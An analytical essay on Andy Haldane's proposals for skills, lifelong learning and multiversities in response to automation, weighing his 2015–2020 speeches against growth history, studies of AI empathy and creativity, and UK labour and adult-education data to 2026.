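# Andy Haldane's proposals on skills, lifelong learning and human-centred work after automation

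## Why Haldane thought automation called for new institutions, 2015 to 2018

Andy Haldane, a British economist, was chief economist of the Bank of England until 2021, then chief executive of the Royal Society of Arts (RSA), and has been president of the British Chambers of Commerce since February 2026. He was a teenager in Yorkshire in the early 1980s, when steel, textiles and coal were contracting and unemployment there came close to 13%, and he has said this is why he took up economics. From 2015 he warned that automation could displace workers on a large scale. In response, from 2018 onwards he developed proposals to teach social and practical skills as well as academic ones, educate people throughout their working lives, and build institutions that help displaced workers move into new jobs.

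Automation is the use of machines or software for tasks that people used to do. Displacement is the loss of work to machines, before counting any new jobs. Hollowing out is the loss of mid-skilled jobs while higher-skilled and lower-skilled jobs remain or grow. Technological unemployment is lasting joblessness that arises when machines replace work faster than new work appears. Haldane was fairly confident that large displacement was coming, but he never claimed to know whether technological unemployment would follow.

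### The 15 million estimate

Haldane set out the worry in *Labour's share*, a speech to the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British trade unions, on 12 November 2015. Most of the history in the speech is reassuring. Since 1750 UK labour productivity had grown by about 1.1% a year and real wages by 0.9%, while the share of the population in work was around 50%, about the same as in the early nineteenth century. Machines displaced workers, but they also made goods cheaper, which left people with more to spend on things that other workers had to produce. The transitions were rougher, and in US manufacturing mid-skilled workers fell from 40% of the workforce to 23% between 1850 and 1910, while the shares of skilled and low-skilled workers both rose.

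To gauge the next transition, Haldane used estimates from Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, who had given each US occupation a probability of automation over the next few decades. Bank staff matched these probabilities to UK occupations, multiplied each by the number of people employed in that occupation, and added up the results. The total was up to 15 million jobs in the UK, and the same method gave 80 million in the United States.

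Suppose an economy has 1 million clerks, with a 90% probability of automation, and 1 million carers, with a 20% probability. The method adds 900,000 and 200,000 to get 1.1 million jobs at risk. But if each occupation either disappears or survives as a whole, the economy will lose zero, 1 million or 2 million jobs, and 1.1 million is the average of these outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

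The UK figure of 15 million was nearly half of all jobs. (Haldane put unemployment at 5.3%, or 1.8 million people, which implies about 32 million in work.) Only 35% of employment, or roughly 11 million jobs, was in occupations with a probability of automation above 66%. So at least about 4 million of the 15 million comes from adding up smaller probabilities in other occupations.

Haldane called the estimate "broad brush" and warned that such projections "may be far too pessimistic", as earlier ones by the economists David Ricardo and John Maynard Keynes had been. It counts displaced jobs without subtracting new ones, and its timescale is vague. The press notice for the speech, the Bank of England's *Labour's Share* (2015), refers only to "many millions" of jobs at risk over "the next several decades". The estimate also depends heavily on whether machines take over whole jobs or only some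 tasks within them. By 2018 Haldane was citing estimates that ranged from 10% to 50% of the global workforce, depending on that assumption, and joking that he was partly to blame for the "cottage industry" producing them.

He closed the 2015 speech with three long-run remedies: "relax, retrain and redistribute". Relaxing meant letting working hours fall, as Keynes had predicted they would. Haldane doubted that this would be enough, because work gives people a sense of worth and social ties as well as pay. On retraining, he thought schools focused too much on reading, writing and arithmetic, where machines were already ahead or catching up, and he wanted as much effort put into "social CVs" as into academic ones. Redistribution could mean moving income from rich to poor, or changing who controls companies so that workers own a share of the robots. Haldane was therefore already arguing for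 different skills in 2015, alongside an argument about ownership that he largely left out of his next major speech on the subject.

### Growth as the avoidance of slumps

Haldane gave that speech, *Ideas and Institutions*, at Oxford University on 23 May 2018. He had changed his mind about what causes economic growth, and now questioned the usual account that inventions do (Haldane, 2018). The timing fits that account, since world income per head grew by less than 0.1% a year for most of the last millennium and by about 1.5% a year from around 1750, and the spinning jenny, the water frame and Watt's steam engine all date from the 1760s and 1770s. But Haldane pointed out that people had produced transformative inventions for centuries, such as the windmill, the mechanical clock and the printing press, without setting off sustained growth.

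He found an alternative in the work of two economic historians. Broadberry and Wallis (2017), in *Growing, Shrinking and Long Run Economic Performance*, used annual data reaching back to the thirteenth century and separated the years in which an economy grew from the years in which it shrank. Average growth is then a matter of arithmetic:

average growth = (share of years growing × growth rate in those years) − (share of years shrinking × rate of decline in those years)

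On Haldane's figures, the UK economy grew by 5.3% a year in expansions between 1300 and 1700 and shrank by 5.4% a year in contractions. Expansions took up slightly more than half the time. If their share was 51%, average growth was about 0.1% a year (0.51 × 5.3 − 0.49 × 5.4). Later, growth in expansions was slower, at 3.2% a year, but contractions took up only 30% of the time and the economy shrank by 2.2% a year during them. Average growth was therefore about 1.6% a year (0.7 × 3.2 − 0.3 × 2.2).

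Contractions matter so much that the economy would have shrunk by about 1% a year if expansions had slowed to 3.2% and contractions had stayed as frequent and deep as before 1700.

Haldane measured the later expansions from 1750, but the frequency and depth of the later contractions from 1700. He also gave figures from 1900 onwards, when contractions took up 17% of the time and averaged minus 3.4%, so they had become rarer but not milder. Broadberry and Wallis's figures for British income per head use the same dates for growing and shrinking and show the same pattern, though average growth is lower.

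| Period and source | Years growing | Rate in those years | Years shrinking | Rate in those years | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1300–1700, Haldane | about 51% | 5.3% | about 49% | −5.4% | 0.1% |
| From 1700 or 1750, Haldane | 70% | 3.2% | 30% | −2.2% | 1.6% |
| 1700–1750, Broadberry and Wallis | 50% | 4.76% | 50% | −4.31% | 0.23% |
| 1750–1800, Broadberry and Wallis | 54% | 2.47% | 46% | −1.98% | 0.43% |
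| 1800–1870, Broadberry and Wallis | 61% | 3.00% | 39% | −2.73% | 0.79% |

Average growth rose between 1700–1750 and 1800–1870 because less was lost in shrinking years. The loss from those years fell from 2.15 percentage points to 1.05, which more than offset a fall in the contribution of growing years from 2.38 points to 1.85.

Haldane's description of the early expansions as "ideas-fuelled" is harder to accept. In the second half of the sixteenth century, harvest swings meant that British farm output rose by an average of 18% in years of growth and fell by an average of 15% in years of decline. Much of the rapid growth before 1700 was probably recovery from a bad year, so it is weak evidence that the flow of useful inventions was steady all along.

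### Did institutions make the difference?

Haldane inferred that after 1750 societies had used institutions to keep technological upheaval from turning into long slumps. He described two kinds. Enabling institutions give workers new skills. His main examples were compulsory schooling, which began in 1880 for children aged 5 to 10 and reached age 16 by 1972, and universities, which enrolled about 3% of young people in 1950 and 49% in 2016. Insuring institutions cushion the loss of a job with money, housing or other support. He named friendly societies (mutual savings and insurance clubs) and trade unions, which paid unemployed members before the state did. He also cited the Young Men's Christian Association (YMCA), founded in 1844 to house and support young men who had left the countryside for factory work, and the National Insurance Act of 1911.

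The growth arithmetic cannot settle whether any of these was the cause. It establishes that rarer and shallower contractions mattered, and many things could have made them so. Broadberry and Wallis worked through four candidates before they came to institutions:

- Farming is volatile, and its share of the economy fell. But applying the sector shares of 1841 to the performance of 1270–1348 raises average output growth only from 0.16% to 0.19% a year.
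- Steady technical progress could turn a small decline into slow growth. The growth of British productivity, after allowing for capital, labour and education, did pick up, but only from 0.05% a year in 1760–1780 to 0.35% in 1831–1873, which is too little to explain the change.
- Slower population growth could have protected living standards, except that the English population surged after 1750.
- Peace would have helped, but economies often made the transition while wars were intensifying.

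That left institutions as the "ultimate" cause, and Haldane was right to report this as Broadberry and Wallis's conclusion. But the institutions they have in mind are rules, not schools and unions. They distinguish "identity rules", which courts and rulers apply differently depending on who someone is, from "impersonal rules", which treat everyone alike. Under identity rules, a business deal is only as safe as the powerful people behind it. When a shock changes who holds power, deals collapse, trade and specialisation shrink, and output falls. Under impersonal rules, deals survive the change. The case for this mechanism is mostly theoretical, and retraining displaced workers plays no part in it. In the abstract of the published version, *Growing, Shrinking, and Long-Run Economic Performance*, Broadberry and Wallis (2025) describe institutions as working "through political stability". They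 also replace war with stabilisation policy among the four candidates, which is a little closer to Haldane's insuring role, since he counted the Bank of England among the safeguards against recession.

The timing of his examples is also a problem. The British loss from shrinking years fell from 2.15 points in 1700–1750 to 0.91 in 1750–1800, before the Friendly Societies Act of 1819 and long before compulsory schooling. Haldane could reply that literacy, public spending and early unions, all of which he mentioned, were already growing by then. His later examples fit a later change better. Across 18 European and New World countries, the share of years in which income per head shrank stayed at about a third from 1820 to 1950, then dropped to 12% between 1950 and 2008, when welfare states and secondary schooling were widespread, though much else also changed after 1950.

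The growth data only weakly support the claim that schools, unions and insurance produced modern growth, but Haldane's practical case does not depend on it. He also pointed to the early nineteenth century, when British output rose while wages stagnated and many displaced workers had still not found other work by mid-century. These workers needed new skills and an income in the meantime, regardless of the long-run growth rate.

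### Why he expected AI to be different

Haldane argued in Oxford that when machines had taken over manual tasks in the past, displaced workers had moved into jobs that required thinking, and schools and universities had prepared them for those jobs. Artificial intelligence threatened to close that route because machines would now do cognitive work as well. More workers could then lose their jobs than in any earlier industrial revolution, and more new jobs would be needed to avoid technological unemployment. He added that no one could be confident about the net effect. The evidence available in 2018 was mixed. Researchers had found that each additional industrial robot per thousand US workers lowered the employment rate by 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points, but results for Europe conflicted.

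The contrast between manual machines then and thinking machines now is too sharp. In his 2015 speech, Haldane himself attributed the hollowing out of the labour market in the late twentieth century to computers already replacing cognitive tasks. AI looks more like an extension of that trend to harder cognitive work than a clean break.

Haldane concluded that new institutions were needed again. He noted that others had written a good deal about new forms of insurance, and he concentrated on enabling institutions. He proposed that universities become "multiversities" that would teach people of all ages the skills of head, hands and heart, meaning cognitive, technical and social skills.

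Haldane took the argument to a much larger audience in an interview on BBC radio's *Today* programme, recorded in June and broadcast on 20 August 2018 (Meakin, 2018, *BOE's Haldane Calls for Skills Revolution as AI Threatens Jobs*). According to the BBC's *Bank of England chief economist warns on AI jobs threat*, he said Britain would need a skills revolution to keep "large swathes" of people from becoming "technologically unemployed". He argued that hollowing out could be much greater than before, with machines "both thinking and doing". He called lasting technological unemployment a more open question than at perhaps any earlier point in history, a much more cautious claim than the headlines made. He also returned to insurance, and City A.M.'s *AI could lead to mass unemployment, warns Bank of England* reports that he asked governments either to reskill people who lose their jobs or to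 give them access to money, loans, healthcare or housing. UK unemployment was then 4%, a four-decade low.

### Has AI reduced UK employment by 2026?

Some researchers think it has begun to. A team at King's College London analysed millions of job postings and LinkedIn profiles from 2021 to 2025 and found that firms whose workforces were highly exposed to AI had cut total employment by 4.5% on average, and junior positions by 5.8%, PoliticsHome reported. Morgan Stanley, the investment bank, surveyed companies in five industries that had used AI for at least a year. British firms reported a net 8% fall in jobs over the past year, about twice the international average, according to HRD's *AI job cuts hit UK hardest*. The 8% figure is a poor guide to the whole economy. HRreview noted that Morgan Stanley's analysts had picked the industries most exposed to AI and described the result as a downside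 scenario.

Broader surveys have found much less. Curtice (2026), in *Jobs-pocalypse or productivi-splosion?*, summarised a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in several countries. About 70% of their firms used AI, but more than 80% reported that it had changed neither employment nor productivity over the previous three years. They expected it to reduce employment by about 0.7% over the next three years, mainly through fewer new hires. If British firms matched that average, the loss would be roughly a quarter of a million jobs, far fewer than Haldane's 15 million, though his figure covered decades.

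The most careful UK analysis is *Canaries in the column?* by Schlicht (2026) of the Bank of England. Schlicht ranked occupations by their exposure to AI and compared online job adverts from 2023 to early 2026. Adverts fell by 15% in the most exposed third of occupations, 10% in the middle third and 6% in the least exposed. The steepest falls were in customer service (23%) and administrative work (22%). In 2015, Haldane had listed administrative and clerical jobs among those most at risk. But adverts measure hiring, not employment, and the exposed industries also moved furthest towards remote working, which makes junior staff more expensive to train. Firms were also correcting for over-hiring after the pandemic and paying higher minimum wages and National Insurance contributions. Schlicht judged it premature to attribute the decline to AI.

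A comparison with the United States supports that caution. Carrier Management (2026) reported that American firms had seen almost the same productivity gains from AI as British ones, but had created more jobs than they cut. If AI alone explained the British losses, similar gains should have produced similar losses there. AI is probably contributing to weaker hiring, especially of junior and clerical staff, but no one appears to have shown yet that it has reduced total UK employment. The King's College data end in 2025 and Schlicht's in early 2026, so neither captures the effect of the more capable models released since.

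## Head, hands and heart: the skills Haldane expected people to keep

In the Oxford speech of May 2018, Haldane also forecast which skills would keep their value. For 300 years, he argued, demand had shifted from the technical skills used in routine work towards cognitive skills, which raised the wage premium for cognitive skills. He thought the shift might now reverse. The human skills he thought would be hardest to reproduce in a robot were creative and intuitive thinking (head), bespoke design and manufacture (hands) and social skills (heart). He called social skills, which included empathy, negotiation, relationship-building and resilience, "perhaps the biggest potential growth area of all".

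The forecast was only that people would have "some comparative (if not always absolute) advantage" over robots for "the foreseeable future".

### What comparative advantage promises

A producer has an absolute advantage in a task if it gets more done in an hour than another producer, and a comparative advantage if it gives up less of something else to do the task. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can make 60 diagnoses or hold 6 conversations with patients, while a doctor can make 3 diagnoses or hold 3 conversations. The system has an absolute advantage in both tasks. But it gives up 10 diagnoses for each conversation, while the doctor gives up only one, so the doctor has a comparative advantage in conversations. If patients need 6 conversations, the clinic loses 60 diagnoses by assigning them to the system and 6 by assigning them to the doctor.

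This makes Haldane's claim easy to defend, because someone who is worse at everything will usually still have a comparative advantage in something. But it also makes the claim less comforting, because the example assumes that machine time is scarce. If the clinic can cheaply run a second copy of the system, it no longer has to choose between diagnoses and conversations. Whether it keeps the doctor then depends on how good the machine's conversations are, what the doctor costs, and whether patients want to talk to a person.

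### Creative thinking

Haldane based his doubts about machine creativity on how search algorithms work. A hill-climbing algorithm starts with a rough solution, tries small changes, keeps those that help and stops when none does. It quickly finds the best solution near its starting point but can miss a better one further away. Haldane thought that finding the better solution often took a leap of intuition, which was much harder to program because no one could set out the steps in advance. He also expected people to go on programming, testing and overseeing the machines.

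Haldane went further that November in *The Creative Economy*, a lecture at the Glasgow School of Art (Haldane, 2018). He called imagination "a uniquely human attribute" and defined creativity as imagination with action. Since machines could already retrieve knowledge faster and more cheaply than people, he wanted "creativity-academies" to replace schools that worked as "knowledge-factories". He thought people could learn to be creative but schools were teaching them not to be. His evidence was that scores on standard creativity tests peak at about age six, around when children start school, though the timing alone does not show that schools cause the decline.

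One of Haldane's own examples counts against the claim that imagination is uniquely human, because in it a machine made the first imaginative move. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game broke with conventions that players had built up over thousands of years. Haldane was just as interested in the fourth game, which Lee won after an equally unconventional 78th move. He suggested, perhaps rightly, that the shock of the machine's move had helped Lee find his own, and called this "co-evolution".

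The mathematics of 2026 is much stronger evidence. On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results from an internal AI model, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Under the conjecture, even when some choice of values satisfies 99% of the equations in a system, finding values that satisfy just 1% is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in a large class that includes many with no known fast solution. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, said the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". A code here is a way of writing information with built-in redundancy, and she had expected a proof to use a different, more natural one. The model had tried about 4,000 open problems and solved roughly a tenth of them, using about three hours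 of heavy computing per solution.

These are the kind of problems Haldane thought would stay with people. Whole communities of mathematicians had spent years on them without knowing which steps would lead to a proof. His claim covered solving problems as well as writing stories, and for problems it no longer holds. Mathematicians had stated these problems precisely, though, and software can check many of the answers. Nothing comparable exists for a novel, so the proofs do not show that a machine could replace Roald Dahl, one of Haldane's examples in Glasgow.

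His prediction that people and machines would work together has held up better, though the roles were partly reversed. The main creative idea in the proof came from a machine, and Moshkovitz then spent weeks working out why the proof succeeds, with colleagues and another OpenAI model, before explaining it to other researchers in talks. She could also imagine a good future for mathematicians with "vision/creative ideas" that AI would help them check and carry out. If she is right, people may keep an advantage in choosing problems for longer than in solving them.

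### Bespoke design and craft

Haldane based his case for hand skills more on consumer demand than on the limits of robots. He accepted that routine technical tasks were already disappearing, but he expected people to want more unique and scarce goods as the world grew richer. He cited rising demand for rare art and for independently made food and drink. Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, had spoken of a new class of artisans.

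Better robots won't necessarily hurt an artisan whose customers care who made what they buy. But scarcity limits how many people can earn a living this way. If a potter's bowls are expensive because there are few of them, a million new potters would bring the price down. When the price of rare art rises, much of the gain goes to collectors who already own it. Luxury craft is therefore unlikely to employ more than a small share of the people in the 15 million jobs that Haldane once estimated were at risk from automation.

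Haldane could have made a better case with repair, building and installation. These are also non-routine technical tasks, since every site is a little different, and far more people need them than need handmade goods. How long people keep doing this work depends on robots, and AI's results in mathematics are a poor guide to that because a proof requires no dexterity. The design half of "bespoke design and manufacture" looks more exposed to automation, because much of it is cognitive work that needs no robot.

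### Can machines match people's social skills?

Haldane made two claims about the heart: that social skills would be hard for robots to replicate, and that people might still prefer a human even if robots could replicate them. The evidence on these two claims points in opposite directions.

In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five multiple-choice tests to six language models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In one question, a colleague who has just lost his job starts crying ten minutes before your next meeting, and you choose among five responses. Each model took each test ten times. The researchers compared the models' scores with those of the people in the tests' original validation studies, which had samples of 112 to 200, many of them students. The models averaged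 81%, compared with 56% for the people.

| What the test asks | Models | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pick the most effective action for someone in an upsetting situation | 78% | 52% |
| Identify what someone is feeling, or what caused it | 78% | 60% |
| Identify which two emotions someone is feeling | 85% | 67% |
| Pick the most helpful thoughts when you are upset at work | 86% | 56% |
| Pick the best response to an upset colleague or client | 75% | 45% |

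Some of these questions may have been in the models' training data, since three of the tests are freely available online. But the models led by 18 to 26 points on those three tests and by 30 on the test of regulating one's own emotions at work, whose questions are copyrighted. Memorization is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result. ChatGPT-4 also wrote new versions of all five tests, which were about as difficult as the originals in a study of 467 people.

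A high score shows that a model can identify the response that experts or psychological theory recommend. A nurse or teacher also has to notice a problem before anyone describes it, choose when to speak, and live with the consequences. The researchers left out the part of one test that measures the ability to read emotions from nonverbal cues. A multiple-choice test also does not cover negotiation or resilience, which Haldane counted among social skills.

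AI also does well at writing free-form replies, which is a harder test. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, ran four experiments in which 556 people compared written responses to someone's personal experience. Participants judged the AI responses more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders, and they still rated AI above human writers when they knew who had written each response.

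AI's empathic replies tend to follow a formula, a weakness that would barely show in a single exchange. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* compared 3,265 replies from six models with 1,290 written by people. One set sequence of moves, such as validating a feeling and paraphrasing it, fitted 83% to 90% of the AI replies, or 60% to 83% in a fresh sample. The human replies varied more. A patient or pupil who heard the same sequence every week might come to like it less, though ratings of single replies can't show whether that happens.

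Haldane's first claim has therefore proved wrong for written empathy. The emotional-intelligence tests used models from around the end of 2024, so current systems can probably do better.

### Do people prefer a human anyway?

In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the preference for human empathy in nine studies with 6,282 participants. They gave people who had described an emotional situation an AI-written reply, labelled as written by either a human or AI. People rated the replies labelled as human as more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. Ratings fell when people suspected that the supposed human had used AI. Workers who use AI to write their messages may therefore lose part of what makes a human reply valuable.

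In another experiment by one of these researchers, 40% of people were willing to wait up to two years for a human response, according to the science magazine Nautilus.

Outside the laboratory, people choose whether to hear from a human or a machine, and the two also say different things. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let participants choose between a human and an AI, truthfully labelled, before they saw a reply. In the first three studies, participants imagined themselves in a situation, such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died. In the fourth, they described events from their own lives.

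| Study | Participants | Who wrote the human replies | Chose a human | AI's lead in ratings (seven-point scale) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 152 | Five student research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 196 | Student research assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| 3 | 195 | Crisis responders and highly rated members of the public | 62.1% | 0.18 |
| 4 | 148 | Members of the public, one for each participant | 58.4% | 0.26 |

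People chose a human more than half the time but then rated the AI replies higher. AI's lead nearly disappeared when the human writers were good, so the large gaps in the first two studies were partly due to weaker human writers. AI also had no reliable lead over the better writers in how authentic the reply felt or how connected participants felt to its author. Participants valued effort, which some critics of AI empathy say makes human sympathy worth more, but they thought the AI had put in more effort than the humans.

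The preference for humans is real, but it is too weak to protect most jobs by itself. People chose the machine roughly four times in ten, even though choosing a human was free. In ordinary life, a person often costs more and takes longer to reach. The psychologist Desmond Ong, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, points out that he can text an AI at 2 a.m. and it will keep replying for as long as he needs. The humans in these experiments were strangers, though, and people may care much more about keeping a doctor, teacher or carer they already know. Wenger and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this.

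### The doctor valued for manner

Haldane used medicine to show how a job might change. Algorithms with access to a patient's records would take over much of diagnosis and prescription, but patients would still want someone to discuss the results in person and with empathy. He told his Oxford audience that bedside manner mattered most in surveys of patient satisfaction, ahead of clinical competence.

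His footnote for this gives only a link to a study of online reviews by Vanguard Communications, a marketing and public relations firm for medical practices. The firm had published two by then, and the link does not show which he meant. Vanguard Communications' *Online Doctor Reviews* (2013) covered 3,617 reviews of the 300 worst-reviewed doctors in two specialties across four American cities. Of the low ratings, 43.1% were mainly about indifference or poor bedside manner, 35.3% about customer service and 21.5% about medical skill. Vanguard Communications' *Study* (2016) covered nearly 35,000 reviews from across the country. In that study, 4% of complaints were about examination, diagnosis, treatment or outcome, and 96% were about poor communication, disorganisation and delays.

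Neither supports what Haldane said. Complaints show which failures patients notice, not what patients value most. Most people can tell when a doctor is rude or an hour late, but few can tell when a diagnosis is wrong. If most doctors are competent, few patients will complain about incompetence, however much they care about competence. Many of the complaints also had little to do with empathy. The firm's chief executive concluded from the 2016 study that "the waiting room trumps the exam room". Software could probably fix many of the scheduling and billing problems.

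A survey by the healthcare company Press Ganey has a similar limitation. According to MDedge's *Online reviews most important factor in choosing a doctor*, it asked what patients weighed "besides excellent care" when giving a doctor five stars, so the results don't compare bedside manner with the quality of care. Bedside manner, at 63%, ranked below customer service, cleanliness and communication. By November 2018, in Glasgow, Haldane was saying only that patients often placed human skills "among the most highly-valued", which is much easier to defend.

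His forecast could still be right without the footnote. If every clinic had the same excellent diagnostic software, patients would have no reason to choose between clinics on diagnosis, so bedside manner would matter more. But AI may compete on bedside manner too. In a 2023 study described by Wenger and colleagues, researchers took medical questions that verified doctors had answered on an online forum and had a chatbot answer them as well. Medical professionals who did not know which answer was which preferred the chatbot's in 78.6% of 585 cases, and rated its answers higher for both quality and empathy.

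That was very different from a consultation. The doctors were writing to strangers, and the judges were professionals, not the patients. Nobody examined a patient, broke bad news face to face or took responsibility for what happened next. Still, Haldane expected machines to take over diagnosis and leave the conversation to doctors, but machines can already do much of both, at least in writing. Doctors have surer advantages in physical presence, accountability and their relationship with the patient. Of these, Haldane mentioned only that patients would want advice in person.

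### Will social skills pay more?

In Oxford, Haldane's evidence on pay was about the past premium for cognitive skills. For the future he relied on forecasts of demand. In Glasgow he cited a forecast that jobs needing strong social and emotional skills would grow by 25% by 2030, and jobs needing creativity by 30% to 40%. The lower figure for social skills fits poorly with his view that they might have the most room to grow, though 25% growth could still add more jobs if that group is larger to begin with. Higher demand also does not guarantee higher pay. If AI displaces many office workers and many of them retrain as carers, the extra supply could hold down carers' wages even as the number of jobs rises.

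Comparative advantage does not guarantee good pay either. In the clinic described earlier, suppose machine time costs £60 an hour and the system holds 6 conversations an hour, so each costs £10. A doctor who holds 3 an hour equally well can earn at most £30. If machine time falls to £6 an hour, that limit falls to £3, although the comparative advantage is unchanged. But if patients will pay £20 more per conversation to talk to a person, the limit rises to £63.

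The pay of people in social jobs will depend heavily on whether Haldane's second claim is right, and on how much people will pay to deal with a human. Wenger and colleagues' participants did not have to pay for a human reply, so their choices don't measure this. In Britain, pay in these jobs will also depend on politics, because the state funds most healthcare and schooling and much of social care. Patients and parents may strongly prefer a person and still not get one if the government decides that a machine is good enough.

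## Multiversities, vocational training and retraining for adults, from 2018

In Oxford in 2018, Haldane proposed that universities teach people new kinds of skill throughout their working lives. He said a child born then could expect to live to about 100 and work for 60 or perhaps 70 years, changing occupation several times. Someone who graduates at 21 and works for 60 years still has 41 years of work left at 40, when much of what they learned may be out of date. But universities mostly taught cognitive skills to people who had recently left school. His multiversities would admit people at any age and give technical and social skills the same standing as cognitive ones.

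Campus Morning Mail noted in its report of the speech that Clark Kerr, a former president of the University of California, had already developed an idea called the "multiversity". In *The Uses of the University* (1963), Kerr wrote that large American universities had become many separate communities of students, researchers and professional schools under one administration, producing knowledge for national purposes. A university could fit this description while admitting hardly anyone over 25.

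Haldane took two principles from *The Idea of a University*, which John Newman, later a cardinal, published in 1852: that students should learn from a range of disciplines instead of specialising rigidly, and that universities should mainly spread knowledge rather than discover it. Haldane thought breadth would help people make leaps of imagination. He admitted to applying Newman "with a twist". His case for the multiversity is mostly about work, which is a large departure from Newman, who valued a liberal education for its own sake.

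Haldane said that changing careers takes resilience, problem-solving and flexibility, and that people best acquire these in their early years. If he was right, a university for all ages would reach many displaced workers too late to teach them some of what they most need.

### Clinics for weaker firms

The second half of the plan was for companies. Haldane distinguished between how long a country or firm takes to start using a technology (adoption) and how intensively it then uses it (penetration). The average lag before a country adopted a technology fell from over a century in the eighteenth century to between 20 and 50 years in the twentieth. Britain's weakness was penetration. More than 90% of its businesses had internet access, but the share selling online rose only from 17% in 2009 to 23% in 2016.

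Haldane thought Britain had a long tail of unproductive companies because existing technologies and practices spread slowly from leading firms to the rest. In the ten years to 2014, productivity grew by an average of 8% a year in the top 1% of firms and by less than 1% a year in the other 99%.

Some universities already helped new companies develop inventions. Haldane wanted business parks attached to universities to act as "diffusion clinics", advising existing companies on management, logistics, robotics and AI. His model was Germany's network of Fraunhofer institutes, which universities and industry had run jointly since 1949. The 72 institutes took on 6,000 to 8,000 projects with companies each year. Britain had about ten Catapult centres, which had started work from 2011 onwards and concentrated on innovation.

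Even the German network is small compared with the problem. Britain has roughly 1.4 million businesses with employees, so British clinics completing 8,000 projects a year would need about 175 years to reach them all, even if they never helped the same firm twice. To make much difference to the tail, they would have to work with groups of firms or through suppliers and trade bodies.

Economists also disagreed about how much the tail explained. Haldane's colleague Patrick Schneider had found that workers in the top quarter of the productivity distribution accounted for a good part of the slowdown since the financial crisis. Haldane replied that this was consistent with a lengthening tail. That may be right, but Schneider's finding limits what clinics could achieve. They might narrow Britain's productivity gap with France and Germany, which Haldane put at roughly 30%, but would do less to reverse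 a slowdown that happened largely among the better performers.

There is still a good reason to put training and diffusion in one institution, because when a clinic recommends software to a firm, somebody there has to be able to use it. Grant (2026), in *Building an AI-ready workforce*, published by the Learning and Work Institute, estimates that AI could raise UK productivity by up to £80 billion by 2035, but says that the workforce does not yet have the skills to adopt it on that scale. This projection is for AI and doesn't show that any particular course would work.

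### What Haldane left open

Haldane did not say in the speech who would fund multiversities, teach in them or pay for adults' time out of work. The last of these may be the hardest to resolve, because a 45-year-old who studies for a year may give up the income that supports a family, while a school leaver gives up a junior wage. He also did not explain why universities were a better choice than further education colleges, which already taught technical skills to adults and might have done more with more money.

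From 2018 Haldane chaired the Industrial Strategy Council, an independent group that advised the government on its industrial strategy. In October 2019 the council's *UK Skills Mismatch 2030* estimated that another 7 million workers, about a fifth of the workforce, could lack the skills their jobs required by 2030. About 80% of the 2030 workforce already had jobs, so better schools could not close the gap in time.

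The McKinsey Global Institute built the model behind the estimate. According to FE News' *#Skills2030*, the model projected the supply of and demand for skills from 2017, then assigned workers to occupations to minimise the total mismatch. Real labour markets match people to jobs less neatly, so the shortage could be worse. But the model assumed no new policies and no change in how much companies trained their staff, so the 7 million figure is more a warning about inaction than a forecast.

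The largest acute shortage was in basic digital skills, affecting 5 million workers. About 800,000 workers were likely to be acutely short of the skills needed to teach and train others. This smaller shortage may matter more for Haldane's plan, because a country short of trainers will struggle to retrain millions of people quickly.

A month later, Haldane wrote the preface to the Centenary Commission on Adult Education's *A Permanent National Necessity* (2019). The report's title was a description of adult education from a 1919 government report. Haldane now expected automation to disrupt "many, perhaps most, jobs" and destroy a large number. He also wrote that adult education's social and civic benefits might be greater than its economic ones, an argument that played little part in his Oxford plan.

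The Commission's recommendations covered much of what Haldane had left open. The Commission wanted an extra £1 billion a year for community education and further education colleges. It also wanted employers to give staff paid time off to learn, and the regulator to require every university to provide adult education. Haldane called the recommendations "powerful and compelling" without singling any out. The money was modest for the size of the task, at about £143 a year for each of the Council's 7 million under-skilled workers.

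The Commission wanted to reverse a steep decline in adult learning. The share of working-age adults in learning had risen from 11% in the early 1990s to over 20% ten years later, but had fallen below 15% by 2018. The number of part-time students entering higher education had roughly halved in under a decade.

Haldane and three other Council members then oversaw a study of what was holding training back. *Rising to the UK's Skills Challenges* (Lyons, Taylor and Green, 2020), published in June 2020, found that British employers invested little in training by international standards, partly because they were unsure of getting a return. It also cited Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) research showing that workers at the highest risk of automation were less likely to take part in adult learning than those at lower risk. A multiversity that made no effort to recruit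 high-risk workers might therefore mainly attract people who needed it less.

The Council judged that the government's existing reforms were probably too small. But the people it interviewed wanted existing policy to evolve, with more stability, which is hard to reconcile with remaking the whole university system. In a Guardian article that the Centenary Commission on Adult Education publicised, Haldane still called for a "large-scale, sure-footed and front-loaded" skills programme to prevent "economic long Covid". The government closed the Council in 2021.

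### English policy in December 2026

England has since adopted policies that resemble parts of the multiversity, but they have other origins. In 2019, a government-commissioned review of education after 18, led by Philip Augar, recommended a lifelong loan allowance. This led to the Lifelong Learning Entitlement, a single loan system for study at different points in people's lives. Mellor (2026) reported in *LLE applications delayed again for ‘testing'* that the Student Loans Company had postponed the opening of applications by a month for extra testing. Applications opened on 30 October 2026 for courses starting between January and August 2027.

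The Student Loans Company's *Applications for the Lifelong Learning Entitlement (LLE) are now open* (2026) sets out the loan terms. A new student can borrow up to £39,160 for tuition, enough for about 480 credits or four years of full-time study, at about £82 a credit or £2,450 for a 30-credit module. Earlier student finance counts against the total, so a graduate who used three years' worth in their twenties would have roughly one year left, which on Haldane's figures might have to cover another half-century of work.

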